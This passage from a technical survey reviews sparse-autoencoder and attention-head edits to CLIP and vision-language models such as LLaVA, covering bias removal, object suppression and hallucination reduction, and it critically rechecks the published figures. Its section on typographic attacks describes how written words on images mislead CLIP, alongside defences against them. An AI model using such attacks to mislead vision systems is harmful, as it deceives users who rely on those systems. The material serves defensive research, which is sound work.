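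The main table makes the strict result look better than it is by pairing a worst-group accuracy of 24.61% with an overall accuracy of 71.95%, which came from a different SAE. The SAE that reached 24.61% had an overall accuracy of 68.99%, and the one that reached 71.95% lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

The neuron control is hard to interpret on this dataset. Both accuracy figures stayed the same to the last decimal in every layer, under both rules. Under the strict rule, 29 of the 36 SAE results were also unchanged. The search probably chose thresholds that removed nothing, in which case the control shows only that this rule found no neurons worth removing.

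The best layers were 7 and 8 for CelebA and 2 for Waterbirds. Under the relaxed rule, they were 9 for CelebA and 5 for Waterbirds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that spread-out features such as backgrounds are best removed in early layers, before they mix with other features, and local features such as hair in later layers. Two datasets are too few to establish this.

This kind of correction may not require an SAE. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits the final embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/32 into 50 concepts without using an SAE, then removes the background concepts. It reports a 22.6% improvement in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Differences in setup may explain part of the gap between the two studies' results.

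### When removal ruins the classifier

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) classified hair colour in CelebA and tried to remove gender information from CLIP's final embeddings. They selected the SAE features that differed most between images of men and women and compared several ways of removing them.

The worst-group score in the table is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The skew measures how far the gender balance of retrieved images differs from that of the dataset, and lower is better.

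| Edit | Gender skew | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Zero the features and decode | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Project out their decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Project out an axis built from encoder weights | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| The same, with interpolated weights | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Setting the features to zero and decoding almost halved the skew but left the classifier barely better than guessing. This edit also discards the reconstruction error, and the table has no row for reconstruction alone, so removing the features may not explain the whole drop in performance.

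Projection avoids that problem. Bărbălau and colleagues combined the encoder weights of the selected features into one axis v and subtracted each embedding's component along it:

x′ = x − v(v·x)/(v·v)

This edit reduced the skew most, but it still lowered the worst-group score considerably. Interpolating the encoder weights before the projection restored nearly all of the lost score but reduced the skew less, and it used the SAE only to find a direction.

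### Whether another autoencoder gives the same result

The effect of removing features also depends on the SAE. At layer 9 on CelebA, under the relaxed rule, worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.44% to 86.67% across four SAEs that differed in how they enforced sparsity or in their training images. Even changing the random seed can alter the effect.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP (an encoder similar to CLIP), changing only the seed between SAEs. He paired features from two SAEs by their decoder directions and removed each feature in a pair separately. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects on the encoder's output was at most half the size of the first effect.

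Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and SAE size. None passed when Li shuffled the pairs, so the matches aren't due to chance. But someone who retrains an SAE can't assume that removing the corresponding feature will have the same effect. Removing a whole set of features, as in the CelebA experiments, may be less sensitive to the seed than removing one.

### Words that mislead CLIP

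If someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify the photograph as a tiger. In this kind of attack, called a typographic attack, the written word pushes the photograph's embedding towards the word's meaning. SigLIP is also vulnerable, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots.

Joseph and colleagues applied their selection rule to ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and to a copy of it with misleading words added to the images. They then also selected any feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a feature already selected. In total, they selected 495 of the 49,152 features in CLIP's last layer, about 1%. Removing them lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

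They compared the edit with Defense-Prefix, a method from 2023 that adds a trained token before the class name in CLIP's text encoder. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of attacked images:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| SAE features removed | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Joseph's team write in their introduction that the method beats the state of the art. On its own, it beats Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by one percentage point, or about one of the dataset's 110 images. Combining the two methods is clearly best on Disentangling, but only ties with Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 and with the SAE method on PAINT.

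Removing SAE features clearly helps compared with no defence, and combining it with Defense-Prefix improves on Defense-Prefix alone on at least one benchmark. This is a good result for an edit that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. But the paper reports no control using random features or neurons for this task, so it does not show that SAE features were needed.

### Silencing attention heads instead

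Other researchers have defended CLIP by editing its attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer that move information between tokens. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first trained simple classifiers on the CLS token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

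They then ranked the heads by how much of the CLS token's attention to the image fell on patches containing text. Going down the list, they silenced a head, by setting its contribution to the CLS token to zero, if this improved accuracy on attacked images. They stopped before accuracy on clean images had fallen by a total of one point. They silenced 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of 288 in the next larger one.

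Across five models, accuracy on RTA-100 rose by 11.9 to 16.6 points. Accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images changed by between -0.66 and +0.64 points, and the largest loss on any clean dataset was 1.74 points, on aircraft types. The method also worked on a medical version of CLIP. Misleading text lowered its accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and silencing the heads raised it to 81.4%.

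The edit makes CLIP much worse at reading, lowering its accuracy on a word-recognition test by about 8 to 30 points. The small losses on clean object photographs therefore understate the harm. Joseph's team did not report a reading test, but removing 495 features linked to text may well have a similar effect.

Hufe and colleagues also tried running a text detector on each image and blurring any text it found. This beat their own method on attacked ImageNet-100 images in all five models, with almost no loss on clean images. But the detector has to run on every image, whereas silencing heads adds no computation. Blurring is still worth considering first for anyone who wants only a robust classifier.

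### A matched comparison

In November 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues found the heads without class labels (*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*). They trained a transcoder with a separate set of features for each head. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input.

Two scores identify the heads that respond to text. The clarity score measures how similar the images that activate a head's features are. Features that respond to text tend to score low because the images that activate them have little in common except writing. The text-attribution score measures how strongly the patches that contain text drive the features. The dictionary is used only to select the heads. The edit then redirects the CLS token's attention in those heads from the image patches to itself, without changing any features.

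They tested all the defences on the same five CLIP models. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

| Defence | Clean images | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 45.6 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 70.9 | 63.7 |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 82.4 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 75.8 |

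The abstract reports that accuracy on clean images falls by at most 1%, but this is only the average. On the largest model, choosing heads by clarity lowered it by 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points by silencing a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on clean images. However, average accuracy on attacked images then fell by 0.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the benchmark.

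Their comparison omits the SAE method because its code was not available. The method's 72% on RTA-100 is higher than any figure in the second table, but its model started from 66%, not 55%. The fairest available comparison is each method's margin over Defense-Prefix on a small model. The SAE method was one point behind on RTA-100, one ahead on PAINT and four behind on Disentangling. On ViT-B/16, the smallest model in the matched comparison, choosing heads by text attribution was ahead by 3.1, 2.9 and 2.5 points respectively. This modestly favours editing heads, though the two versions of Defense-Prefix may differ. Liu and colleagues suggest that SAE steering has a performance ceiling close to that of Defense-Prefix, but one SAE experiment on one small model is not enough to establish that.

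Their random control is more demanding than the one for SAE features, because silencing random heads does change the output. They drew 20 random sets of heads for each model. Across models, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9 on attacked ImageNet-100 images, and from a loss of 3.9 points to a loss of 11.6 on clean images. The heads chosen by clarity beat the best random set on every model, though by only 0.2 points on the largest.

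The learned dictionary contributes less than the method's description suggests. On ViT-B/16, ranking heads by text attribution predicted their effects better without the dictionary (rank correlation 0.65) than with it (0.57). The clarity score, which does need the dictionary, did best at 0.71. Its main advantage is that it works without adding text to any images. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), from the same group, had already replaced the dictionary with random directions in each head's output and reported better results than earlier defences.

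Vision-language models read the patch tokens, so to protect them Liu and colleagues set the selected heads' output to zero for all tokens. The accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on questions about attacked images rose from 49.9% to 52.3% on the easy set and from 46.1% to 47.5% on the hard set. On the easy and medium sets, zeroing random heads worked about as well. InternVL3.5's accuracy did not improve.

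## Removing or replacing an object in what a model reports

After an edit, a vision-language model has to omit or rename one object and still describe the rest of the image correctly, whereas a classifier only has to pick a better label. The two cases in which LLaVA stopped mentioning the knives and the laptop were hand-picked. Larger tests suggest that it is often easier to stop a model from naming an object than to keep it from inventing something in the object's place.

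### Choosing and suppressing a concept's features

*SAUCE* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats suppression as a form of unlearning, which means making a trained model lose a piece of knowledge. Li and colleagues trained one L1-penalised SAE for LLaVA-1.5-7B and another for the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, using ImageNet photographs and activations from the second-to-last layer of each model's image encoder. The SAEs have 64 features per activation dimension, for a total of 65,536 for LLaVA and 81,920 for Llama. Training on a single H100 GPU took 54 hours for LLaVA and 72 hours for Llama.

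To find the features of a concept, the method compares images with and without it. If μᵢ is the average activation of feature i, its score is

Sᵢ = μᵢ(with) / Σⱼ μⱼ(with) − μᵢ(without) / Σⱼ μⱼ(without)

This is the feature's share of all activity on images with the concept, minus its share on the others. SAUCE takes the highest-scoring features, multiplies their activations by −0.5, decodes, and passes the result on. In the notation used earlier, with K for the selected features,

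x′ = x̂ − 1.5 · (sum of aₖdₖ over all k in K)

SAUCE subtracts the sum one and a half times, whereas zero ablation would subtract it once, so the token ends up pointing away from the concept. The edit also goes through the reconstruction, so it discards the reconstruction error on every token it changes.

Like the selection rule that Joseph and colleagues used on CelebA, the score can select features for things that merely accompany the concept, such as water when the concept is boats.

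Li and colleagues trained the SAE on only the last image token, to capture "global image-level features". This is an odd choice because the last token in a standard vision transformer is the bottom-right patch, not the CLS token, and an SAE trained at one position may fit tokens at other positions less well.

### Forgetting and retention

The tests cover 60 concepts: 20 objects, 10 sports, 10 colours, 10 emotions and 10 materials, with 50 test images each. GPT-4o judged whether a description still mentioned the concept, and a second test used a direct question to the model about whether the concept was in the image. Two retention scores measure how well the model still recognises other concepts from the same domain and from other domains. MME is a general benchmark of tasks such as counting and recognising landmarks.

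All four baselines change the model's weights. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on images of the concept, and two variants add a term that protects other abilities. The fourth, preference optimisation, was usually the strongest. The table compares it with SAUCE, in per cent:

| Model and concepts | Method | Forgotten, descriptions | Forgotten, yes/no | Kept, same domain | Kept, other domains | MME |
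|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, objects and sports | SAUCE | 86.3 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 90.1 |
| | Preference optimisation | 74.6 | 77.9 | 84.7 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| LLaVA, abstract | SAUCE | 83.1 | 87.4 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| | Preference optimisation | 61.3 | 64.6 | 80.3 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| Llama, objects and sports | SAUCE | 93.8 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| | Preference optimisation | 78.0 | 80.1 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 91.4 |
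| Llama, abstract | SAUCE | 86.3 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 86.5 | 90.7 |
| | Preference optimisation | 62.5 | 65.7 | 82.2 | 88.3 | 93.1 |

SAUCE's forgetting rates were on average 18 percentage points above those of the best baseline. On MME, it scored 0.1 to 2.4 points below the best baseline in all four settings. The baselines also tend to fail in more annoying ways. For example, preference optimisation often made the model refuse to describe the picture at all.

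The table has no row for the unedited models, which makes the forgetting rates hard to interpret. The object list includes "bulbul" and "langur", which LLaVA might well call a bird and a monkey without any edit. The table also has no row for the SAE with no features changed, so the loss on other concepts could come from the reconstruction as much as from the suppression.

Retention on other concepts also does not guarantee an intact description of the edited picture. In the paper's own examples, LLaVA gives confident but wrong answers. It originally described one picture as a small bird with a red head on a branch. After the "bird" edit, it reported a large red and black cat on a surface. After the "green" edit, it described the tree as yellow, as intended, but also described the bird as brown and white. Li and colleagues present both as precise edits that leave the rest of the image alone.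 In other examples, LLaVA described a volleyball court as a tennis court and a wooden boat as a plastic one.

### Attacks, transfer and several concepts at once

Li and colleagues tried to recover forgotten concepts in LLaVA by translating the question into Chinese and by compressing the model's weights to four bits. Forgetting in yes/no answers fell by about 5% for SAUCE and by more than 10% for the two strongest baselines. Translation is a mild test of SAUCE, though, because SAUCE edits the image encoder, which never receives the question. Removing the SAE is a more obvious attack, and it restores the original model completely. SAUCE is therefore better described as a filter for whoever controls the running model than as unlearning.

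The SAE trained for LLaVA-1.5-7B also worked in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has the same image encoder, with 84.3% forgetting in descriptions and 91.5% retention within the domain. In LLaVA-1.6, whose encoder processes four times as many pixels, forgetting was 59.0%, retention was 51.8%, and MME fell to 40.7%. Much of the measured forgetting in LLaVA-1.6 is therefore probably general damage to the model.

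Suppressing several concepts together did not make forgetting worse, and the average of the retention and MME scores fell by less than 5%. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision–Language Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports the opposite for reasoning tasks. Editing one set of task-related features could modestly improve accuracy, but editing two sets together caused large unintended changes in the answers and lowered accuracy, even when the edits were matched in size. Features for reasoning may overlap more than features for cats and boats do, which could explain the difference.

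### A less favourable test of SAUCE

In *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran SAUCE as a baseline on two smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B. One task was to make the models forget dogs and elephants but keep five other categories, and the other was to make them forget three public figures but keep seven others.

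They also counted substitutes. A language model read each answer and flagged it if it confidently named exactly one specific animal, or one specific person, other than the target. The table shows results in per cent for the original prompts, with the average over four general benchmarks in the last column:

| Model and task | Edit | Forgotten | Kept | Confident substitute | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
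| Qwen2.5-VL, objects | None | 5.0 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| | SAUCE | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, objects | None | 1.5 | 98.7 | 0.0 | 66.2 |
| | SAUCE | 51.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, faces | None | 22.3 | 80.6 | 3.7 | 59.9 |
| | SAUCE | 93.7 | 70.6 | 20.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, faces | None | 67.7 | 61.3 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| | SAUCE | 99.0 | 30.4 | 97.3 | 60.8 |

These results are far worse than the original ones. On objects, SAUCE either destroyed nearly everything or left half of the target mentions, and in both cases scores on general benchmarks fell badly. Smaller models and less careful tuning may explain part of the gap, but a method this sensitive to its settings is hard to rely on.

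The result in the first SAUCE row depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt asked for a detailed caption instead of a description, retention rose from 0.1% to 59.6% and forgetting fell from 99.8% to 63.5%. If the SAE sat in the image encoder, as in the original method, the model received the same visual tokens with both prompts. Those tokens must then have contained enough information to name most of the retained objects, even though the model almost never named them when asked for a description.

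### Substitutes for the missing object

SAUCE produced no confident substitutes on the object task, but the definition of a substitute is narrow. An answer counts as free of hallucination if it mentions no animal, invents two animals, or invents a piece of furniture, so a model that has largely stopped working can get a perfect score. On faces, where the model has to give a name or decline, SAUCE raised the rate of false names by 17 and 31 percentage points.

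The clearest evidence on why substitutes appear comes from Jia and colleagues' own method, which retrains the image encoder by reinforcement learning and uses no SAE. It penalises the word to be forgotten and rewards a more general word, such as "animal" for a dog, or an apology for a face. With both the penalty and the reward, Qwen2.5-VL gave confident substitutes in 0.25% of object answers and 1.3% of face answers. Without the reward, the rates rose to 27% and 99.7%, while forgetting in descriptions hardly changed. So a model trained only to avoid a name will often produce another one, and it helps to reward a truthful alternative, which suppressing SAE features does not provide.

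### Bringing image tokens into a text dictionary

SAUCE needs example pictures to find its features. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead reuses SAEs that other researchers had trained on the text activations of language models and whose features already have labels. In its system, VISTA, a user who wants to remove a cat looks up the text feature for cats.

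In an ordinary LLaVA-style model this works poorly, because text SAEs reconstruct visual tokens badly, at least in the early layers. VISTA trains the projector to fix that. The projector here is a single linear map, and the image encoder and the language model stay frozen. Training minimises

loss on the answer text + average over layers of ‖SAE(v) − v‖²

where v is a visual token's activation inside the language model. The second term covers the first five layers and pushes the projector towards tokens that the text SAE can rebuild.

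As a check, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active features in each layer and asked another language model whether any of their labels matched something visible in the image. With the encoder DINOv2 and the language model Gemma 2 2B, alignment roughly tripled the average match rate. VISTA reached 63% on ordinary images and 58% on images from other domains, such as clip art and sketches.

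The edit itself is additive steering:

removal: v′ = v − 10·d(cat)

replacement: v′ = v + 10·d(dog)

It applies only to the patches inside the object's bounding box, in the first three layers of Gemma or the first two of Llama. The boxes came from human annotations in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, so a practical version would need an object detector.

To check that the edit does more than suppress a word, Kravets and colleagues tried it on a photograph of a cat on a couch. When they steered the cat's patches, the model's output described a dog on a couch with a pillow. When they steered the text tokens instead, it described a dog playing in the grass next to a cat. This result supports their view that VISTA changes the perceived scene, but it comes from a single photograph.

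### Removal and replacement on 100 photographs

The main test uses 100 COCO photographs in which the target object fills 2% to 30% of the image. A language model gave 2 points for a clean edit, 1 point if the edit worked but the description gained details not in the picture, and 0 if the edit failed.

Both vision-only baselines steer CLIP. VisionSAE is Kravets and colleagues' name for the approach of Pach and colleagues, and PatchSAE is the autoencoder that Lim and colleagues used to study ImageNet classes. Kravets and colleagues adapted it for steering. The language model for the VISTA rows is Gemma 2 2B, and each cell gives the number of clean edits, edits with invented details, and failures:

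| Method | Encoder | Patches edited | Removal | Mean score | Replacement | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionSAE | CLIP | All | 11 / 84 / 5 | 1.06 | 8 / 49 / 43 | 0.65 |
| VisionSAE | CLIP | Object | 24 / 23 / 53 | 0.71 | 23 / 14 / 63 | 0.60 |
| PatchSAE | CLIP | Object | 5 / 55 / 40 | 0.65 | 34 / 31 / 35 | 0.99 |
| VISTA | DINOv2 | Object | 47 / 49 / 4 | 1.43 | 59 / 28 / 13 | 1.46 |
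| VISTA | I-JEPA | Object | 8 / 25 / 67 | 0.41 | 17 / 47 / 36 | 0.81 |
| VISTA | CLIP | Object | 18 / 4 / 78 | 0.40 | 7 / 4 / 89 | 0.18 |
| No alignment | DINOv2 | Object | 10 / 2 / 88 | 0.22 | 3 / 0 / 97 | 0.06 |

The reported gains of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement are ratios of mean scores, 1.43 to 1.06 and 1.46 to 0.99. The gain for removal comes from fewer invented details. VISTA and VisionSAE on all patches removed the object from the description about equally often, in 96 and 95 cases, but VISTA added invented details 49 times and VisionSAE 84 times. Even VISTA, the best method here, invented details in about half of its successful removals.

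The comparison also changes the encoder along with the method, since the baselines run on CLIP and VISTA's winning version runs on DINOv2. When VISTA uses CLIP too, it scores below every baseline in the table on both tasks. No vision-side SAE was tested on DINOv2, so the gains can be credited only to the combination of encoder and alignment, not to the text dictionary alone. Alignment does clearly matter within DINOv2, because without it the same text directions failed in 88 of 100 removals.

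VisionSAE may also have been at a disadvantage. Kravets and colleagues describe it as an SAE trained on CLIP's global (CLS) tokens, but the SAE that steered LLaVA in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* was trained on randomly chosen tokens, most of them patch tokens. If the baseline used a CLS-token SAE, it was editing a type of token it wasn't trained on.

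The scoring is lenient about omissions. A description that omits the cat along with the couch and the pillow, and adds nothing, would still earn 2 points for removal.

Besides editing objects, Kravets and colleagues show three edits to more abstract properties of a dog. Steering the dog's image patches with a feature for sadness, sleep or danger reversed the model's answer to a related question, such as whether the dog is safe to approach. The paper gives no success rate for this kind of edit.

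### Why the image encoder matters

Limiting an edit to the object's patches makes sense only if those patches hold the information about the object. Kravets and colleagues measured this by finding the visual token that most strongly activated an object's feature and checking whether it was inside the object's bounding box. With Gemma 2 2B, that token was inside the box 92.7% of the time for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA (an encoder trained to predict missing parts of images) and 20.1% for CLIP.

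They attribute the difference to training. CLIP's objective rewards a good summary of the whole image and does little to keep each patch's content in place. DINOv2's training also rewards local detail. In their examples with CLIP, editing the patches of a cat or a bird did not change the description.

Good localisation does not guarantee successful removal. With the larger Gemma 2 9B, CLIP's localisation score rose from 20.1% to 64.2% and its mean replacement score rose from 0.18 to 0.62, but its removal score fell from 0.40 to 0.36. DINOv2 worked with all three language models tested, with removal scores from 1.29 to 1.46 and replacement scores from 1.46 to 1.56.

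### The price of alignment

VISTA can't simply be switched on in an existing model, because it needs a newly trained projector. That takes about 200 GPU-hours for the smaller language model and 290 for the larger ones. The effect on ordinary performance varies. The table gives total scores on MME (out of 2,800) and accuracy in per cent on GQA, a set of questions that require reasoning about images:

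| Encoder and language model | MME, ordinary projector | MME, aligned | GQA, ordinary projector | GQA, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Gemma 2 2B | 1,204 | 1,108 | 43.5 | 42.1 |
| DINOv2, Gemma 2 9B | 1,446 | 1,381 | 47.4 | 47.3 |
| DINOv2, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,301 | 1,478 | 41.0 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, Gemma 2 9B | 1,509 | 1,301 | 49.6 | 44.2 |

With DINOv2, alignment lowered the Gemma models' scores by 5 to 8% on MME and only slightly on GQA. Llama improved on both benchmarks, and Kravets and colleagues suggest that alignment acts as a helpful regulariser in this case. But the unaligned Llama model did worse on GQA than the unaligned model with the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, so the improvement may instead reflect a poorly trained ordinary projector. CLIP with Gemma 2 9B had the largest drop, 14% on MME.

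### Early layers for removing, later layers for adding

In *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment*, Shu and Li trained a joint SAE, which breaks LLaVA's vision and language activations into one shared set of features. They looked for strongly correlated pairs of vision and language features for concepts such as food and animals, and intervened on them in both directions. Early-layer features were necessary for linking the image to the concept, while later-layer features were increasingly sufficient to steer what the model wrote. These results suggest that suppressing a concept works best in early layers and adding one works best in later layers.

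This could explain why some removals fail. A late feature may be able to put "cat" into a description even though the model doesn't depend on that feature to mention a cat, so deleting it would have little effect.

VISTA fits only half of this pattern, since its edits worked best in the first few layers for both removal and replacement. This is possibly because VISTA edits only visual tokens. If the language model has already copied the relevant information into the text tokens by the later layers, editing the visual tokens there would be too late to remove or replace an object.

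### Why removal fails

A concept may have more features than the edit removes. In the survey by Kulkarni and colleagues, each name used from the longest word list applied to about 12 features on average. Some of these features will represent different things under the same label, but others are probably redundant. SAUCE suppresses a set of features, whereas VISTA subtracts a single direction and leaves any related ones in place. Redundancy may explain why some removals fail, but this is still a hypothesis. One could test it by suppressing a concept's features one after another and recording when the model stops naming the object.

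The evidence that an object's information spreads across patches is more direct. When Kravets and colleagues applied VisionSAE only to the object's patches instead of all patches, failed removals rose from 5 to 53 out of 100. Editing fewer tokens is also a weaker edit, which may account for some of the increase. Still, the result is consistent with CLIP's poor localisation score. In CLIP, editing only the object's patches often fails to remove the object, but editing every patch usually makes the model report something that isn't in the image.

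The language model can also fill the gap from context. After VISTA removed the cat from the couch, the model described a person sitting there in a white shirt and a red scarf. Kravets and colleagues argue that subtraction leaves a "semantic void", which the language model fills with something plausible, and that replacement works better because it supplies the content. With DINOv2, replacement gave more clean edits than removal for all three language models. But context can't be the whole explanation, because removing a bird from a branch produced a fish hanging from the tree, and nothing about a forest suggests a fish. It seems more likely that the patches still indicated some kind of animal, or that subtracting the bird direction happened to push them towards fish. A language model could also infer the original object from its surroundings, such as a boat from a harbour, but these studies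 don't test that separately.

Successfully changing the encoder's features may not determine what the language model reports. Papernotes' *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026), a summary of a conference paper on ambiguous pictures like the duck-rabbit, reports that 72% of such images activated CLIP features for both readings at once. LLaVA's encoder thus often provides evidence for both descriptions, and steering could switch the model from one to the other for only some of the images.

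Finally, a concept's feature direction learned from text embeddings may not match its direction in image embeddings. *Same Concept, Different Directions* finds this mismatch even in models that place both in a shared space. It may explain why most removals and replacements using text directions failed in the unaligned version of VISTA.

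## Reducing mentions of objects that are not there

Vision-language models often mention objects that a picture doesn't contain, such as a fork on a table of cakes and fruit. Researchers call this object hallucination. Deliberate object removal starts from a known target, but an edit to reduce hallucination has to weaken false concepts and preserve true ones when nobody knows in advance which are which.

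### How the tests count invented objects

POPE tests a model with yes/no questions about 500 COCO photographs, such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Each of its three sets has 3,000 questions, six per photograph, so one percentage point of accuracy is 30 answers. Half of the questions in each set are about objects that are present. The sets differ in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset (popular), or from objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph (adversarial).

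Higher accuracy doesn't have to mean fewer hallucinations, because a model also loses points when it denies that a real object is there. Papers usually report accuracy together with F1, a score that combines how many real objects the model confirms with how often its "yes" is right. The two figures are enough to separate the two kinds of error. If the model says yes to a share p of the real objects and a share q of the absent ones, then

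accuracy = (p + 1 − q) / 2

F1 = 2p / (p + q + 1)

All the rates of correct and false "yes" answers in this section come from solving these equations for p and q.

For CHAIR, the model instead describes each image in detail, and a program compares the objects in the description with COCO's annotations. CHAIR-S is the percentage of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR-I is the percentage of mentioned objects that are invented. Shorter captions improve CHAIR-S even if each mentioned object is just as likely to be invented. If that chance is 10% for each object independently, a caption with ten objects has a 65% chance of containing an invented one, compared with 41% for a caption with five. CHAIR-I is 10% in both cases.

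Hua, He and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example of how CHAIR-S can mislead in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*. When they steered InstructBLIP too strongly, CHAIR-S fell from 45% to a seemingly near-perfect 0.8%, but CHAIR-I rose from 13% to 22% and the average output became nearly four times as long. CHAIR-S can be that low while CHAIR-I is that high only if the long outputs mentioned hardly any objects.

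### Strengthening the features that noise weakens

The main method that edits the image encoder is Contrastive Neuron Steering (CNS), developed on LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper's Matryoshka SAE has about 65,000 features, with at most 20 of them active at once. Ten features were among the 20 most active for every image. These "always-on" features respond to general textures and patches of colour. The others are "image-specific" and respond to things like cats or grass.

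To find out which kind matters, they set each kind to zero and ran POPE's random set (all figures in per cent):

| Features set to zero | Accuracy | "Yes" to real objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.63 | 87.0 | 17.8 |
| Always-on | 84.68 | 87.4 | 18.0 |
| Image-specific | 63.08 | 49.7 | 23.5 |
| Random, outside the top 20 | 84.31 | 86.5 | 17.9 |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that image-specific features are the primary drivers of hallucination, but the last two columns suggest that removing these features mainly made the model miss real objects. It failed to recognise half of them, which accounts for about 19 of the 22 points lost. False "yes" answers increased much less. The random control is also weak, as in the ImageNet ablations, because most of the randomly chosen features were already inactive.

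Their individual cases are better evidence that a single feature can cause a hallucination. In a photograph of a partly hidden sheep, a dog feature was also active. LLaVA described the sheep correctly but said yes when asked whether there was a dog, and suppressing the dog feature corrected the answer. Similar edits removed a hallucinated fork and a hallucinated tennis ball. However, the pictures were hand-picked, and someone had to know the right answer to choose the feature. In another picture, removing a real dog from the output required setting one feature to −100, or three features to only −10 each. This supports the idea that a dictionary contains several features for the same concept.

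CNS automates the choice by running the encoder twice, once on the clean image and once on a copy with added noise. For every feature that isn't always-on, it computes

new value = clean value + λ · (clean value − noisy value)

A feature that noise weakens becomes stronger, and one that appears only in the noisy copy becomes negative. The decoder then turns the new values into the vectors that the rest of the model receives. The best setting was λ = 1 with medium noise. In one example, a camera feature fell from 10.6 under light noise to 9.4 under medium noise, so CNS would have raised it by only about a tenth.

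The decoder is linear, so without the exception for always-on features the whole edit reduces to

x′ = x̂(clean) + λ · (x̂(clean) − x̂(noisy))

No individual feature appears in this formula. One could compute a similar edit from the encoder's ordinary outputs, x + λ · (x − x(noisy)), without training an SAE. Lyu and colleagues do not test this version. In a related method, *SHIELD* (2025) feeds noise to the encoder to estimate which objects the encoder is biased towards, then subtracts the result from the visual tokens. The SAE might still help by filtering the difference between the two images, but testing this would require a direct comparison.

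Leaving the always-on features unchanged is the only step that depends on individual features. Without this step, CNS kept between half and three quarters of its improvement in CHAIR-S, depending on the model.

### Results of CNS

The table shows results without and with CNS, in per cent. Higher is better for POPE accuracy and lower is better for CHAIR.

| Model | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
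|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.6 → 87.8 | 75.9 → 79.2 | 55.1 → 51.2 | 16.4 → 14.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.3 → 86.3 | 75.1 → 78.3 | 50.4 → 47.6 | 14.7 → 13.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.2 → 87.2 | 79.4 → 82.6 | 30.2 → 29.2 | 10.9 → 9.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 83.3 → 86.5 | 74.2 → 77.6 | 57.4 → 52.2 | 17.6 → 15.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 85.2 → 88.2 | 82.5 → 85.9 | 52.1 → 48.7 | 16.7 → 14.2 |

The POPE gains are about three points on every set, but they come from different changes in the answers. On the random set, LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes to fewer absent objects (13.3%, down from 17.8%) and to slightly more real ones. On the adversarial set, its false "yes" answers fell only from 35.2% to 33.6%, while correct ones rose from 86.9% to 91.9%. For the 13B model, false "yes" answers barely changed, from 39.8% to 39.5%. On these hardest questions, CNS mostly helped with finding real objects, which is useful but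 is not a reduction in hallucination.

CNS had small, mostly positive effects on other tests. On HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions, accuracy rose by less than one point. On general benchmarks, CNS raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 50.0 to 50.9 on VizWiz (questions from blind users), from 1,865 to 1,884 on MME, and from 31.1 to 32.4 on MM-Vet. The model samples its answers at random and the tables give no error bars, so it is safest to conclude only that CNS did no visible harm.

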